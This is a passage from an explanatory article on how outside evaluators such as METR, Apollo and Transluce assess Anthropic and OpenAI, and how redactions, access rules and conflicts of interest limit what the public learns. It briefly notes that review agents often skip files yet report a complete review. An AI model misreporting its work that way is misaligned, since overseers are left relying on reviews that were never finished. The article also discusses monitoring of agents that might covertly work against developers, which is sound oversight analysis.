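- internal analyses, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them;
- documents on research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power. Readers therefore know that METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but they can't see its reasoning. METR isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it learned more.

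METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

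The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump, and that allowing for this reduces the figure to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Both may be right. Ord can show that the published evidence is weaker than it looks, but neither he nor any other reader can test the evidence that persuaded METR. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

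It is also unclear whether Anthropic would regard the conclusion as bad news. Faster progress brings the risks sooner, which is awkward for a company whose chief executive has called for a slowdown. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. Letting METR publish this conclusion is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would allow publication of a finding that could only hurt it.

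### A figure just under two

A second document METR published that day provides better evidence of filtering, because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic had set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years' progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two.

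The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

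Anthropic probably believed its public statement, since it thought its estimate was, if anything, too high. But the estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the threshold, and the uncertainty was much larger than that. By leaving out its doubt, Anthropic withheld what an overseer most needed to know, which was that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but calls it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

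The figure resembles the Gujarat auditors' readings just below the pollution limit, though a single reading can't show a pattern. If AI companies keep reporting values slightly below their own thresholds, outsiders will have more reason for suspicion. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications.

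METR's access made a clear difference here, because someone who read only the public report could not have learned about the private doubt. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it left this comparison in.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers' company-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it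 had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
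|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and correct them |

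METR can set its own priorities within the training run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitoring system. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts only six weeks, though the two sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, and Transluce will publish what they requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to employee-level access.

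Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction could exclude important findings. At Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An evaluator who could publish only on released models would have had to omit that increase.

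The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. So at least one overseer will see the bad news in full, though the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and the public has to trust it to act.

### Permission to repeat what an employee said

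UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has authorised and can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's evaluators, they have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. She also says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

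Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this condition from Apollo's announcement. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring program had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo couldn't publish that based on the conversation alone.

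1. Apollo can look for the gap in the records it may see. If it finds it, it can report it, subject to redaction.
2. If it can't, it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement that the program was off.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can report that OpenAI declined an attestation, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There are good reasons to require confirmation, since the engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable if the claim is false. But the rule also relies on OpenAI to confirm bad news about itself. Apollo can disclose a refusal, so OpenAI can't keep completely quiet, but readers may not learn whether it refused to confirm something trivial or something serious. The rule on contacts also creates a career risk, because a worried employee who isn't on the list has to let his employer know that he wants to talk.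 It is as if the billing system's tester could speak to the director's consultant only after telling the project manager.

OpenAI replied to critics that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally.

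### Why companies want to redact

The public shares some of a company's reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Few people would want an evaluator to publish customers' private conversations, or a flaw in a safeguard before the company has fixed it. Companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival.

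McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot from METR's November report and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument is plausible, but it means that better evidence of dangerously fast progress gives a company a stronger reason to hide that evidence. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and companies described the same conflict to Reuters, in which information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky a model is.

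Justified redactions can make unjustified ones harder to detect. In an invented example, an evaluator has 80 findings about a company, half of them favourable. The company has to redact 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable findings to protect genuine secrets. It also redacts another 15 unfavourable findings because they are embarrassing.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the full report | 40 | 40 |
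| Redacted to protect real secrets | 10 | 10 |
| Redacted because they are embarrassing | 0 | 15 |
| Published | 30 | 15 |

A reader of the published findings will think that two thirds of the news is good. If the evaluator can disclose only that the company redacted 35 findings, the reader knows that something is missing but not whether it is mostly good or bad news. If the evaluator can add that 15 of the redactions had no good justification, the reader can guess most of what is missing. METR's right to say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified is therefore very useful. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo addresses the same problem by ruling out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

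Another option is to show the full evidence to someone who can keep it secret. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would protect the information from competitors better than publishing it, and the company would no longer decide alone what its overseers may know. Members of Congress would still need staff who could understand 100 pages on training methods.

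### Evaluators with other business

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units of text a model processes, which customers normally pay for). Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. A rating agency paid by the issuers it rates has a much more obvious reason to please its clients, but an evaluator that needs advanced models for its next study still risks losing access if it offends the companies that supply them.

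Goodfire's position is more disputed. OpenAI calls it an independent assessor, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but a company that might one day sell itself, or more services, to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

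Anthropic has a similar relationship with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models and testing them with simulated attacks. This may well make a model safer, but it causes confusion when the public mistakes a supplier's help for an independent assessment. Companies could avoid much of that confusion by describing such firms as contractors and asking them to disclose what other business they have with the company and whether they hope for more.

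### Who reads the evidence?

Deep access produces more material than a small team can read. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the November report for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 1,100 working hours for the interviews, the internal data, the analysis and a 100-page report. Reading the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, at half an hour each, would take one person about 16 weeks.

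So evaluators have the same reason as any busy overseer to let an AI model do some of the work. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the November report, and METR used most of them for data analysis. Agents that review large collections of files often leave some unopened but report a complete review, so an evaluator who relies on them may unknowingly pass on an incomplete review. Using a model from the company under review also raises a question of independence. Another company's model might be better, but confidentiality rules may prevent the evaluator from sending it the data.

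Evaluators can protect themselves by reading a random sample of the transcripts and comparing their results with the model's. They can also bring their own software. Transluce, which makes a tool for analysing agents' behaviour, has an agreement that lets it use some of its own tools and tests on the OpenAI models it can access.

### What the law adds

All four arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Laws can change that, and the European Union has gone further than most. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The company still chooses the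 evaluator, but Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe the redaction and give the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator who becomes suspicious later can find out what the redaction concealed.

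Another California bill, AB 1405, was introduced in 2025 to create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to spot an auditor with a bad record, but it wouldn't by itself stop companies from picking the most lenient auditor. Gujarat solved that problem by having software assign auditors at random.

Governments can also get information through the courts. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents, even ones it would not have shown an evaluator, but only after something has gone wrong.

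### The five questions

| | Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic's third tier | METR's November report | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | METR ran the pilot, but companies could decline or leave | Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays it? | Not the companies, though they gave free access | The same | The same, with free tokens | METR and Transluce take no payment |
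| What may it see? | Internal models and the information companies provided | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Extensive internal data, with some sensitive topics excluded | Selected models, records and, for some, staff |
| Who controls what it publishes? | METR, but companies could redact non-public facts | METR, but Anthropic can redact in narrow categories | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | The evaluators, subject to redaction and, for Apollo, attestation |
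| Does anyone check it? | Readers, from the published evidence | Readers, from the published evidence | Readers, mostly from one index | An OpenAI board committee sees Transluce's full findings, and readers see the rest |

The last row is the weakest, because reading a report isn't the same as repeating the measurements. OpenAI has given its four evaluators largely different jobs, so they may not test each other's results. Yet repeating a measurement should be easier here than in Gujarat, because a stored copy of a model stays the same, while a chimney's emissions could change between the auditor's visit and the back-check. If a company kept the copy and the test records, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same model months later.
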